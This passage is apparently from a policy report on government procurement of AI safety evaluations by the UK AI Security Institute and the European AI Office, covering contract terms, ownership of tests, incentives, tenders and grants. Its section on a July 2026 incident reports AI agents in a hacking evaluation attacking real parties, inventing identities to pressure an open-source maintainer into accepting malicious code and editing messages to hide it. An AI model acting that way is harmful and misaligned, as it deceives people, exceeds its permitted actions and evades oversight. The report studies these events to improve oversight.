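Under clause 5, if the buyer's act or omission causes the supplier's failure, the supplier gets more time and its reasonable extra costs, provided that it gives notice within ten working days and can prove the cause. This helps an evaluator whose government client fails to provide a password, but probably not one waiting for an AI company to provide access to its model, since the company is neither the buyer nor its agent.

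The Department of Health and Social Care's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2023), an order for a platform to run medical AI products, widened the definition of buyer's fault to include failures by the AI vendors the department had appointed. A contract to test unreleased models could similarly treat developers' failures as the buyer's fault. The two special terms in the Rethink Priorities order cover only insurance and the early exit.

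Clause 7 lets the buyer reject individuals on the supplier's team, and the supplier must then replace them with suitably qualified staff. Evaluation work depends heavily on a few skilled people, so this right may be more useful to the buyer than most of the clauses about defects.

Under clause 10.3, the buyer may end an order at any time on 90 days' written notice, without giving a reason and without liability. The clause does not give the supplier the same right. Ninety days is half the length of the Rethink Priorities order, so the right had little practical use there. The one-month exit was the stronger power while it was available.

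### Who owns the tests

Under clause 9, each side keeps the intellectual property it already owned, and the buyer owns anything new. The supplier gives the buyer a permanent, free licence to use and change the supplier's existing material as far as the buyer needs it to use the work, including with a replacement supplier. The supplier may use the new material only to carry out the contract, and only while it lasts.

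If Rethink Priorities brought its own software for running puzzles, it kept ownership of the software and DSIT got a licence. The government owns the puzzles written for the order, and the company could not reuse them without permission once the order ended. A buyer wants these terms for a held-out test. But people who wrote the puzzles could still disclose the answers, so secrecy also depends on the contract's confidentiality and security terms. The order includes a security schedule but omits the stricter schedule on secret matters that the health department used. The stricter schedule lets a buyer bar named people from seeing the material and end the contract after a leak.

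DSIT's order to Faculty, a British AI company, is dated eight days after the Rethink Priorities signatures and has different terms. The department has redacted the subject of the work. DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024) gives the institute ownership of what Faculty creates and grants Faculty a permanent licence to reuse it. Faculty must tell the institute before each reuse, and the institute may refuse if it has a reasonable justification. Faculty can therefore build on its work for other clients, but the institute can stop a secret test from reaching an AI developer.

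Official guidance allows such arrangements. The UK government's *Intellectual Property Rights* (2023) advises departments to decide case by case and says that the right to use something often matters more than owning it. A supplier that cannot resell its work may charge more or withhold its best ideas. A department without adequate rights may find that only one company can maintain what it has bought. A more recent template, the UK government's *Call-Off Schedule 1 (Intellectual Property Rights)* (2025), gives buyers numbered options, starting with full ownership.

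The Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme, a British programme of 2026, by contrast reportedly leaves intellectual property with suppliers. That makes sense for a government that wants domestic AI companies to grow, because they can sell the same product again. It would be a poor fit for secret tests, because a held-out test loses value each time someone exploits it. The question officials are meant to ask under the 2023 guidance, who is best placed to exploit an invention, is therefore ill-suited to such tests.

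The guidance also allows a contract to set different terms for different pieces of work. For an order like this one, the obvious split is that the government owns the puzzles and their solutions and the supplier keeps the general software. The supplier could then spread the cost of good tools over several clients, which might lower the price.

### Three routes to a contract

DSIT awarded its earliest contract for evaluations to Trail of Bits, a security company, on 18 September 2023, when the institute's predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, was a few months old. DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023) records a price of £406,100 for developing structured evaluations of cyber abilities.

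This was a direct award, in which the department chose the supplier without a competition. British rules at the time allowed this where only one supplier could do the work for technical reasons, and DSIT relied on a "unique capability" at Trail of Bits. DSIT listed price as the award criterion, but it received only one tender, so price cannot have had much effect on the choice.

The claim of uniqueness is hard to assess from outside. Few companies could have built cyber evaluations of language models in 2023. Less than two years later, 18 bidders competed for a contract for evaluations of cyber and autonomous capabilities, so either the market had grown very quickly or some potential rivals already existed in 2023. A direct award saves the weeks that bidding takes, but the buyer doesn't learn whether other suppliers could have done the work.

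The second route is a call-off, a single order under an arrangement whose general terms are already agreed. GCA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the government's buying guide to RM6200, sets out the procedure. The buyer selects filters that describe its needs, and the system lists every registered supplier that matches all of them. The buyer then invites every supplier on the list to bid against a detailed specification. New suppliers can join at any time, so each list is valid for only two working days. Leaving out an eligible supplier could breach procurement law.

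Call-offs save the buyer from negotiating basic terms, but they are not always quick, given the 84 days in the Rethink Priorities case. The filters are also poorly suited to finding AI evaluators, because RM6200 exists mainly so that hospitals, councils and ministries can buy AI products, such as chatbots and medical imaging software. The Rethink Priorities order came under "AI Discovery, AI Applications, Data and Analytics", and none of those labels would help a buyer find people who are good at making AI systems fail.

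The partner contract of July 2025 was legally another call-off under RM6200, although it bought continuing help with research and evaluations instead of one suite of puzzles. Find a Tender records that 13 of the 18 bids came from small or medium-sized businesses. It also shows an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a final total of £5 million, with no explanation of the difference.

| Supplier | Contract or order date | Value | Selection | Work |
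|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | September 2023 | £406,100 | Direct award | Cyber evaluations |
| Rethink Priorities | Signed December 2024 | £817,500, estimated | RM6200 call-off | Private capture-the-flag evaluations |
| Faculty | December 2024 | Redacted | RM6200 call-off | Redacted |
| Rethink Priorities UK | July 2025 | £5 million | RM6200 call-off with 18 bids | Research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities |
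| RAND Europe | December 2025 | Redacted | RM6200 call-off | Monitoring AI adoption and risks in critical infrastructure |

In the partner competition, quality carried 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value, meaning wider benefits to the community, 10%. A common formula gives the cheapest bid all 20 price marks and the others a proportional share. Under that formula, a bidder that scored 80 out of 100 for quality and asked for £5 million would get 56 + 16 = 72 marks for quality and price, while one that scored 70 and asked for £4 million would get 49 + 20 = 69. If both got equal marks for social value, the first bidder would win despite asking for 25% more.

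These weights suit a service whose quality varies so much. But the markers score a proposal, and a supplier can write a good proposal and then deliver a mediocre test.

The last contract in the table was for a study rather than model tests, and DSIT attached fewer controls to it. DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025) engages RAND Europe, a research institute, for six months. It includes no schedules on service levels or key staff and no service credits, and it leaves the timing of reports to be agreed at the first meeting. A monthly count of missed deliverables would be a poor measure of such a study's value.

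### Why a contractor might cut corners

In 1997, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny published a model of when a government should hire a contractor and when it should use its own employees. Their main example was private prisons.

In the model, a contract fixes a basic service and a price. Whoever manages the service can then make two kinds of effort that no contract can specify in advance. Effort *e* reduces costs by *c(e)*, but it also reduces quality by *b(e)*. Effort *i* raises quality by *β(i)*. Society as a whole gains

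c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i,

where the last two terms are the cost of the efforts themselves.

A contractor keeps all the money it saves and bears none of the damage to quality, so it chooses *e* to maximise *c(e) − e* and cuts costs too far. To be rewarded for an improvement, it has to renegotiate the price, and under the model's assumptions the two sides split the gain equally. The contractor therefore chooses *i* to maximise *½β(i) − i* and improves the service too little.

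Public employees need the government's approval for either kind of change. They get only a small part of the benefit, because the government can often use their ideas without them. They therefore put too little effort into both kinds of change, but they have much less reason to damage quality.

As an example with invented numbers, let *c(e)* = 4√*e* and *β(i)* = 4√*i*, in units of £10,000, and suppose an employee receives a quarter of any net gain. The contractor then puts in £40,000 of effort to save £80,000. Whether this benefits society depends on how much quality is lost for each pound saved.

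| Net gain to society | Contractor | Public employee |
|---|---|---|
| From quality improvements | £30,000 | £17,500 |
| From cost cuts, if each £1 saved destroys 50p of quality | £0 | £4,375 |
| Total in that case | £30,000 | £21,875 |
| From cost cuts, if each £1 saved destroys 75p of quality | −£20,000 | £1,094 |
| Total in that case | £10,000 | £18,594 |

The contractor is the better choice if the loss is below about 63p per pound, and the employee is better if it is higher. For evaluations the loss could easily exceed 63p, because cutting a week of elicitation saves only one engineer's wages for that week and can make a dangerous model look harmless.

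How well the model fits these contracts depends on how DSIT pays. The Rethink Priorities order leaves pricing to a separate schedule, but it allows no expenses on top. If the price was fixed, the supplier kept whatever it saved on staff time and computing.

Faculty, by contrast, charges by the hour from a rate card, so it earns nothing by working less. But its order requires it to pay for computing up to a redacted limit, and DSIT reimburses anything above that. Below the limit, Faculty saves money by running models fewer times. If its work involved testing models, this would give it an incentive to skimp on repeated runs, which are a large part of finding out what a model can do.

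The ownership clause makes matters a little worse by weakening the supplier's incentive to improve its tests. In the model, a contractor has some reason to improve quality because it controls the improvement and can bargain over it. Under the standard RM6200 terms, the buyer owns each new test as soon as the supplier creates it. The supplier is still tempted to save money, as the model's contractor is, but its reward for a good idea is closer to the weak one an employee gets. Faculty's licence to reuse its work restores part of the lost reward.

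Rethink Priorities also had reasons to deliver good puzzles. It is a non-profit organisation, so it cannot pay out a surplus as dividends, and many of its staff presumably care whether the tests work. The capture-the-flag order was due to end on 3 June 2025, and the £5 million partner contract, six times as large, went to its UK company on 1 July. The hope of winning a contract that size is a strong incentive, as long as the buyer can tell good puzzles from poor ones.

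### Which defects the clauses would catch

The standard terms work well for obvious faults in a suite of hacking puzzles but badly for most others.

| Defect | Would the terms catch it? |
|---|---|
| Puzzles arrive late or not at all | Yes. The supplier is in default, and the buyer may withhold payment |
| The code does not run | Yes, under the specification or the 90-day warranty |
| The supplier copied someone else's puzzle | Yes, if the owner complains. The supplier must cover the buyer's losses |
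| A puzzle has no valid solution | Only if somebody tries to solve it in time |
| A puzzle closely resembles public ones | Only if the specification defines how close is too close |
| A reported score is low because of weak elicitation | Rarely. The buyer would have to prove a lack of reasonable skill and care |
| Success at the puzzles does not predict success at real attacks | No, unless the specification sets a test for it |
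| New models solve the whole suite within months | No |

As the last row shows, the contract's warranty lasts 90 days and covers only obvious defects, whereas the institute's standard for bounty submissions wanted tests to stay difficult for 12 to 24 months.

DSIT could have included an optional schedule on testing in the Rethink Priorities order, as the health department did in its own order, but left it out. Under this schedule, the buyer and supplier agree success criteria before each test of the supplier's work. The buyer may send witnesses, who check the documents, watch the tests and can write their own reports. When the work passes, the buyer issues a certificate, and payment for a milestone can depend on that certificate.

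With small changes, that procedure could catch some of the hidden defects. The criteria might require two outside experts to solve each puzzle without help. They might also let the institute's own staff pick a random tenth of the puzzles and try to beat the supplier's reported score for a given model. If the staff did much better, the supplier would get no certificate until it had tried harder. Checking a tenth of the work would take some of the skilled labour that the institute was short of when it hired a contractor, but much less than doing all the work itself.

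The right to end an order without giving a reason is also useful here because, when quality can't be verified, DSIT doesn't have to prove that the work is poor. With weekly meetings, DSIT's staff could notice weak puzzles early and threaten to end the order, although a supplier might feel the same threat when it has unwelcome findings to report.

### Insurance, liability and the July 2026 incident

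A bad evaluation can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the contract. In July 2026 the institute gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with open internet access so they could download tools. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

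In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The institute's security team noticed traffic passing through Tor, a network that hides where data comes from, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. They found no resulting harm, but AISI acknowledged that harm had been only narrowly avoided in several cases.

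The attacks had ordinary causes. The institute had switched off the developers' cyber-misuse filters, as it usually did, to measure the models' full capabilities. Nobody was watching the runs live. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to infer that the exercise had no legitimate solution. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* adds, citing the institute's technical report, that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

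The institute ran this evaluation itself, so no supplier's contract applied. If a contractor had run it and the maintainer had accepted the code, thousands of strangers might have installed it. They could have tried to sue the contractor, the department or both, and the contract's limits on liability would not have bound them because they were not parties to it. The contract would have determined how the contractor and the department split the costs.

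To recover money from the contractor, DSIT would have to show a breach. AISI described open internet access and disabled filters as common practice in frontier evaluations, so a contractor that had made the same choices could argue that it had met the standard of "Good Industry Practice". If AISI had arranged for the developers to disable the filters, the contractor could also blame the buyer under clause 5. DSIT's best argument would be the faulty prompt, if the contractor had written it.

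Even if a claim succeeded, the core terms would cap each side's liability by reference to a fixed sum and a percentage of the yearly charges. Crown Commercial Service's *Core Terms* (2020) for another purchasing system, RM6213, set the cap at whichever is greater. RM6200 originally used £5 million or 150%, but Crown Commercial Service's *DPS Appointment Form* (2022), which suppliers now accept on joining, lowers this to £1 million or 100%.

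It is unclear which cap applied to Rethink Priorities, because the current form dates from after its order. If the greater figure counts, the limit was £5 million under the old wording, since 150% of £817,500 is £1,226,250. Under the new wording it was £1 million. Both limits are fixed sums, so a supplier with a much smaller order would face the same exposure.

The core terms also make the supplier cover the buyer's losses from wilful misconduct by the supplier, its subcontractors or its staff, and under RM6213 this liability is uncapped. An AI agent is not a supplier, subcontractor or staff member, so the clause would probably not apply to an attack that no human intended.

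A liability cap matters only if the supplier can pay up to it, which for a small organisation depends on insurance. DSIT changed only one insurance requirement for Rethink Priorities, reducing employers' liability cover from £5 million to $2 million. That cover is for injuries to the supplier's own employees and would pay nothing to a third party whose computer an AI agent had attacked. The order requires no insurance beyond the standard list. DSIT also dropped the usual schedule on suppliers in financial difficulty and did not ask for a guarantee from another company. These choices make it easier for a small non-profit to take the work and leave the department with most of the cost of a serious accident.

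After the incident, AISI decided that staff must justify internet access for each evaluation, that software should monitor runs as they happen, and that someone should check that every task has a proper solution. A department can write all three requirements into a contract specification. A contractor that let an agent use the open internet unmonitored would then clearly be in breach, and DSIT would not have to argue about what good practice was at the time.

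## The European AI Office's €9 million tender for safety evaluations

In 2025 the European AI Office issued a €9,080,000 call for tenders (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032) for help in judging the risks of general-purpose AI models. Unlike the UK institute, which can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, the Office has legal powers over developers, so a test it buys may become evidence against one of them.

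### Why a regulator buys tests

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, cites three articles of the Act as the reason for the purchase. Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor whether companies comply. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when a company's own information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a company to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

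Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so it needs a credible test before it can use that power. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a request under Article 93. The EU's Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a test that leads to one has to withstand a legal challenge.

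Few regulators employ people who can build such a test. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, warned in 2025 that EU countries were losing technical experts to better-paying technology companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Zenner was talking about national authorities, but the AI Office has to hire from the same market.

The AI Office is also trying to hire its own staff. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 contract posts in the enforcement team during 2027, if the budget allows. At an assumed €90,000 a year each, the 40 posts would cost €3.6 million a year, which is similar to the tender's cost of about €3 million a year over three years. The contractors could start a year earlier, and they bring knowledge of biology and hacking that the Commission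 would struggle to recruit one person at a time. The employees can work on any case, and some of them will presumably have to check the contractors' work.

### Six lots

The AI Office divided the tender into six lots, and an organisation could bid for one without bidding for the rest. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the value of each lot.

| Lot | Subject | Value | Average per year | Known contractors |
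|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | €1.8 million | €600,000 | FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI, with three subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | €667,000 | Unclear |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | €1.8 million | €600,000 | Unclear |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million | €400,000 | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; leader unclear |
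| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech | €1.2 million | €400,000 | Technopolis Group and partners |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | €360,000 | Unclear |

These are modest sums. The UK institute's partner contract for cyber and autonomous capabilities was worth £5 million, more than Lots 2 and 3 together.

Lot 6 covers the software, cloud support and methods for testing models that act on their own, for example in a web browser. The AI Office bought this software in the same tender as the tests, whereas the British institute wrote its equivalent, Inspect, before commissioning most of its outside tests. Unless the contractors agree on a common format early, those working on the other five lots could write tests that they later have to convert.

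### What the contractors have to deliver

Lots 1 to 5 follow the same sequence of tasks, although the scope varies. The contractor and the AI Office first organise workshops, which produce a risk model, a set of scenarios and thresholds that guide the later tests.

The cyber group might, for example, consider a small criminal gang that uses an AI model to attack a hospital. The risk model would break the attack into steps, such as finding a weak point, getting in, moving through the network and avoiding detection. A threshold might be that the AI model completes three of the four steps without help in half of its attempts. The contractor would need a test for each step, and the AI Office would know in advance which result should cause concern. Outside contractors help set these thresholds, which matter a great deal to developers, but the Commission remains responsible for any decision based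 on them.

The contractors then build new tests that are "private to the Commission". They also fit existing public tests into the risk model, which is cheaper, but developers may have seen those tests.

SecureBio (2026), the American non-profit that handles biology in Lot 1, says it will supply its existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for scenarios those don't cover. It will also check quality, measure how well human experts do on the same questions, and build software to make biological testing consistent.

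It is hard to set a useful threshold by comparing models with human experts. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and its collaborators published in April 2025, virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. If the AI Office set its threshold for this test at the average expert's score, models would have crossed it before the contract began. The Office needs a threshold based on what a person could do with the model's help.

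Each contractor must also write a reference procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments. The procedure matters because a model's score can depend heavily on its settings, as GPT-6 Astra's did. A company facing a fine over a high score would argue for the settings that produced a lower one. The Commission will be in a stronger position if it chose its procedure before seeing the result.

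Private tests create a legal difficulty too. Before it fines a company, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The company will want to see the test its model failed. If the Commission shows it, the test is no longer secret, but if it refuses, the company can complain that it cannot defend itself. Several versions of each test would help, because the Commission could disclose one and keep the others secret.

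The remaining tasks continue throughout the contract. The AI Office can request complex work, such as red-teaming or uplift studies, when it needs it. Contractors also give regular briefings on new models, incidents, safeguards, sources of risk and ways of drawing out a model's abilities. This partly solves the problem of tests becoming outdated quickly, because the AI Office pays for upkeep from the start.

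The budget limits how much upkeep the AI Office can expect. Six organisations share Lot 1's €600,000 a year, which covers work from workshops to red-teaming. An equal split would give each €100,000 a year, roughly enough for one specialist.

### Nine months from notice to work

MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported the tender on 2 May 2025, when it was still an advance notice and interested organisations could only sign up for further details. The call was open by 17 July, when BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) gave the deadline for bids.

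| Date | Event | Days since 2 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 | Call open by this date | 76 |
| 25 August 2025 | Bids due | 115 |
| January 2026 | First meeting for Lot 5 | 244 to 274 |
| 2 February 2026 | FAR.AI announces its role in Lot 1 | 276 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine model providers begins | 457 |
| End of 2028 | Work on Lot 5 ends | 1,339 |

FAR.AI's newsletter for the last quarter of 2025, *From Discovery to Deployment*, already mentioned the award, so the formal announcement came some weeks after the decision. Even allowing for that gap, bidders waited around four months for an answer. The British institute's order to Rethink Priorities took 84 days, but that was a call-off under an existing framework agreement.

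AI companies' views of the risks changed during those months. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent on 17 July. In November, while the Commission was choosing between bids or had just finished, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent to carry out most of a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations.

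The AI Office ordered a process for choosing and updating tests and left their contents to be settled later. Fixed tests of the models of May 2025 would have looked dated by the time work began. But this flexibility also made the tender vague. A contractor could easily hold "multiple" workshops and give "regular" briefings without producing anything useful, so the AI Office will have to supervise the work closely unless the detailed specifications are much stricter than the notice.

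### Do safety organisations bid?

SamuelK, who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, complained in July 2025 that AI safety groups were not applying for this kind of funding. In SamuelK's experience, tenders worth millions kept going to the same consultancies, which were good at the paperwork but knew little about the subject. SamuelK gave no figures to support this, and also offered free help from the company, which had an interest in finding new clients.

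SamuelK advised organisations with fewer than 15 staff to find a partner, and thought that those with 15 to 50 might manage alone but only those with more than 50 staff and three years of history could comfortably do so. These were rules of thumb, not conditions of the tender. Bidders also needed at least one substantial earlier project, which was awkward because few governments had bought anything in this field before 2023.

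Buyers can also set a minimum turnover. EU financial rules normally cap this at twice the contract's yearly value, so the AI Office could normally have required at most €1.2 million a year for Lot 1 (2 × €600,000) and €720,000 for Lot 6. A safety group with five employees would probably fall short of either figure. Partners can usually add their turnovers together, so two groups with €700,000 each could jointly meet a €1.2 million minimum.

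Paperwork is another obstacle for research groups, which have to learn what the documents are, while consultancies have most of them ready. The same directorate's specifications for another 2025 tender, the European Commission's *Design, Development and Deployment of Public-Facing Multilingual Chatbots*, run to around 60 pages with their annexes. Bidders have to deal with a declaration on honour, a power of attorney for joint bids, a list of subcontractors, letters of commitment and a separate declaration about conflicting interests.

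SamuelK's company held a webinar for AI safety groups on 18 August, a week before bids were due. That was probably too late for anyone who still needed partners.

Lot 1 nevertheless went to safety specialists. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists three full partners: FAR.AI for red-teaming, SecureBio for biological threats and SaferAI for risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for expertise in CBRN weapons, and Equistamp for engineers to build the tests. SecureBio already had a contract with CAISI, which is the kind of earlier project that bidders need.

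Small or foreign organisations can take part as subcontractors without meeting all the conditions for bidders. According to a tender summary that SamuelK quoted, the rules on which countries could compete did not apply to subcontractors, but subcontractors still had to pass checks for sanctions and misconduct.

Lot 5 fits the complaint better, because its leader, Technopolis Group, is a policy consultancy that had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult and Spark as collaborators, along with academics from Leiden and Oxford. Choosing a consultancy that brought in specialists may have been sensible for discrimination and free speech, which involve a good deal of law and social science.

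Two lots are too few to show whether SamuelK was right about EU tenders in general. The number of bids for each lot would help, but it does not appear to be public.

### The usual terms of an EU contract

EU institutions base their service contracts on a common model. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Framework Service Contract* for writing annual reports is one example. The AI Office can change the model through special conditions, so its contracts with FAR.AI and Technopolis may differ from what follows.

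Under the model contract, the EU owns what the contractor creates for it and receives a free licence to use any pre-existing material included in the results. The British contracts have a similar default. In Lot 1, the EU would own the new private tests, and SecureBio would keep ownership of its Virology Capabilities Test, which AI companies also use. Both sides must protect confidential information for as long as it remains confidential, even after the contract ends.

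Under the model, the buyer may also claim 0.3 × (V/d) for each day of delay, where V is the price of the late item and d is the number of days allowed for it. A test worth €180,000 with a 90-day schedule would cost the contractor 0.3 × (180,000/90) = €600 for each day it was late. The buyer may also reduce the price if the work falls below the agreed standard, but it must first prove the shortfall, which is difficult with evaluations.

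When several organisations bid together, they are jointly and severally liable. If one partner in a €1.8 million contract collapses, the Commission can demand the missing work, or compensation, from any of the others. Subcontractors do not carry this risk because they have no contract with the Commission. That may be one reason half of the Lot 1 organisations are subcontractors.

Cash flow can also be a problem. The European Data Protection Supervisor makes no advance or interim payments, and pays within 30 days of an invoice once it has approved the work. Most suppliers could cope with that on a €200,000 contract for annual reports, but a small non-profit would run out of money on a three-year research contract. The AI Office therefore presumably used the model contract's options for advance or interim payments.

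### Rules on conflicting interests

The model contract distinguishes conflicts of interest from professional conflicting interests. A contractor has a conflict of interest when money, personal ties or some other shared interest compromises its impartiality. It has a professional conflicting interest when its other work, past or present, affects its ability to do the job properly. An evaluator that owned shares in OpenAI would have a conflict of interest. One that had helped OpenAI design the safeguards it was now testing would probably have a professional conflicting interest, because it would be evaluating its own work.

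A contractor must prevent both and tell the buyer in writing if either arises. EU rules also let a buyer reject a bidder whose professional interests could harm the work. The chatbot tender asked bidders to sign a declaration about such interests beforehand.

The AI Act sets a stricter independence requirement for official evaluations. Under Article 92, the Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but they must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. It is unclear which contractors this covers. It does not seem to cover a contractor that only builds a test for AI Office staff to run, but it might well cover one that does the red-teaming itself. That could disqualify many of the best red-teamers, because they also work for AI companies.

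Work for other governments is common but is a lesser concern under these rules. Besides SecureBio's American contract, Find a Tender lists a British contract awarded to SaferAI without competition in October 2025.

The AI Office's code of practice expects developers to hire evaluators themselves in some cases, and the office is still working out what independence should mean for those evaluators. The European Commission planned an online workshop for July 2026 on the independence and qualifications they should have.

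### A grant for the testing facilities

In February 2024, the Commission offered €1.5 million in grant funding to pilot another kind of AI testing. The pilot was for Union Testing Facilities, which would help national authorities check whether AI systems on sale comply with the Act. Both DevelopmentAid and the European Commission's *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024) describe the offer as a call for proposals, the EU's procedure for awarding grants.

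Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* lists a validated set of testing procedures and tools among the planned results. The AI Office later bought something similar by contract, and the Digital Europe Programme funded both. Something other than the deliverables or the funding source must therefore explain the choice of instrument.

The most likely explanation is that the tests were meant for different users. Only the Commission enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so the tests in the tender are for its own use. National market surveillance authorities oversee most other AI systems. The pilot was meant to serve those authorities, and its other deliverables were training material for their staff and recommendations for permanent facilities. This matches the distinction in EU law between buying a service and supporting someone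 else's work.

The Commission also knew less about what it wanted, which would have made a contract specification hard to write. The call opened before the AI Act became law and referred to the regulation's requirements "when adopted". Applicants had to develop an approach to testing, try it on some AI systems, and work out what expertise and equipment a full facility would need.

The recipients of an EU grant normally own their results, and the Commission gets limited rights to use them. This does little harm when the aim is to spread good methods among 27 countries and contribute to technical standards, which was one of the pilot's tasks. It would be a serious weakness in a secret test of whether a model can help with a biological attack.

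The grant was probably no faster than the tender. The call was open for 90 days, and the Commission then had up to five months to choose and three more to sign. Ideal-ist therefore estimates that signature was due by 29 January 2025, 335 days after the call opened. Work on the tender began within 274 days of its advance notice being reported.

### Use in enforcement so far

The contractors had about seven months to prepare before the Commission's power to fine model providers began on 2 August 2026. Private donors tried to speed up the work. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, reports a grant for the manipulation tests that FAR.AI is developing for the AI Office's contractors. It also lists $200,000 for Apart Research, whose six-month task force was to run manipulation evaluations for the AI Office and give it usable measures before 2 August.

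Lot 4, which covers manipulation, averages €400,000 a year, so the extra $200,000 is a large addition. It suggests that the contract's budget or timetable was too tight for what the AI Office needed by August. A donor is also now paying for part of the preparation for a regulator's enforcement work, over which the donor has no formal authority.

There is no public sign yet that the Commission has relied on a contractor's test in an enforcement decision. It has not published thresholds from the workshops or results from the private tests. This is only weak evidence that the work is going unused, since the AI Office could be using it to decide which models to examine and has a reason not to mention tests that are secret. The contracts also have about two years left. A clearer sign that the work is being used would be a request under Article 93 for a company to reduce a systemic risk, because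 the Commission has to base that request on an evaluation.

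## Grants from the UK AI Security Institute

The European Commission's grant for testing facilities was a single pilot, but the UK AI Security Institute has run three grant programmes. The largest is worth more than £27 million, including partners' money, which is over five times the value of the institute's biggest published contract for evaluations.

The institute's three grant programmes fund research on AI safety and security, and none was set up mainly to buy tests. The Systemic AI Safety grants of 2024 paid for research on how society can withstand the effects of AI, for example in hospitals, courts and financial markets. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, covers AI security research more broadly, including new evaluations. The Alignment Project, which began in July 2025, supports work on making AI systems do what people intend.

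### "Fast grants" that took ten months

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the digital secretary Michelle Donelan promised up to £8.5 million for the first programme, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. The scheme was originally called "Fast Grants", as in the title of the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*. The institute planned about 20 exploratory awards, with larger ones to follow.

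Applications opened nearly five months later, with £4 million for the first phase, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The bounty for tests of autonomous systems began three weeks later. The planned dates below come from the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants*, and the announcement date comes from the AI Security Institute's *Blog*.

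| Date | Event | Days since the call opened |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Call opens | 0 |
| 26 November 2024 | Applications close | 42 |
| Mid-December 2024 | Planned date for results of the first sift | About 61 |
| 9 January 2025 | Detailed budgets due from shortlisted applicants | 86 |
| Mid-January 2025 | Planned date for final decisions | About 92 |
| 5 February 2025 | Planned start of projects | 113 |
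| 3 April 2025 | The institute announces the awards | 170 |

The winners may have heard before the public did. But in April the institute still described the research as work for the next 12 months, so the projects probably started about two months late. The call-off for Rethink Priorities' hacking puzzles had taken 84 days, half as long. A two-month delay does little harm to research on how courts should use AI, but it would matter a great deal for a test the institute needed before the next model came out.

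Asking for only a rough budget at first did save time, because the 200 or more applicants who failed the first sift never had to prepare a detailed one.

### Outside reviewers and a possible lottery

Two public funders within UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) ran the competition for the institute: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which mainly supports universities, and Innovate UK, which supports businesses. Under the rules in the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, only people from outside UKRI and the institute could assess applications at the first stage.

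The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that the institute awarded 20 grants from over 300 applications, a success rate of about 7%. More than 150 reviewers first cut the applications to 82. An expert panel led by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then judged those 82 on merit and potential impact, and the institute chose the final 20.

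The rules also allowed "partial randomisation" in the first sift. In such a scheme, reviewers typically pass the best applications, reject the weak ones and choose among the rest by lottery. Suppose there are 300 applications for a shortlist of 82, and reviewers pass 40 and reject 180. The other 80 would enter a draw for the remaining 42 places, each with a 52.5% chance.

The argument for a lottery is that reviewers often cannot tell decent proposals apart. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, asked 43 experts to review 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two scores for the same application were on average no closer than two scores for different ones. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether reviewers can spot a bad proposal. A lottery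 also stops reviewers from favouring famous names near the cut-off, but it can reject a proposal that a well-informed reader would have supported. The institute does not appear to have said whether it used a lottery.

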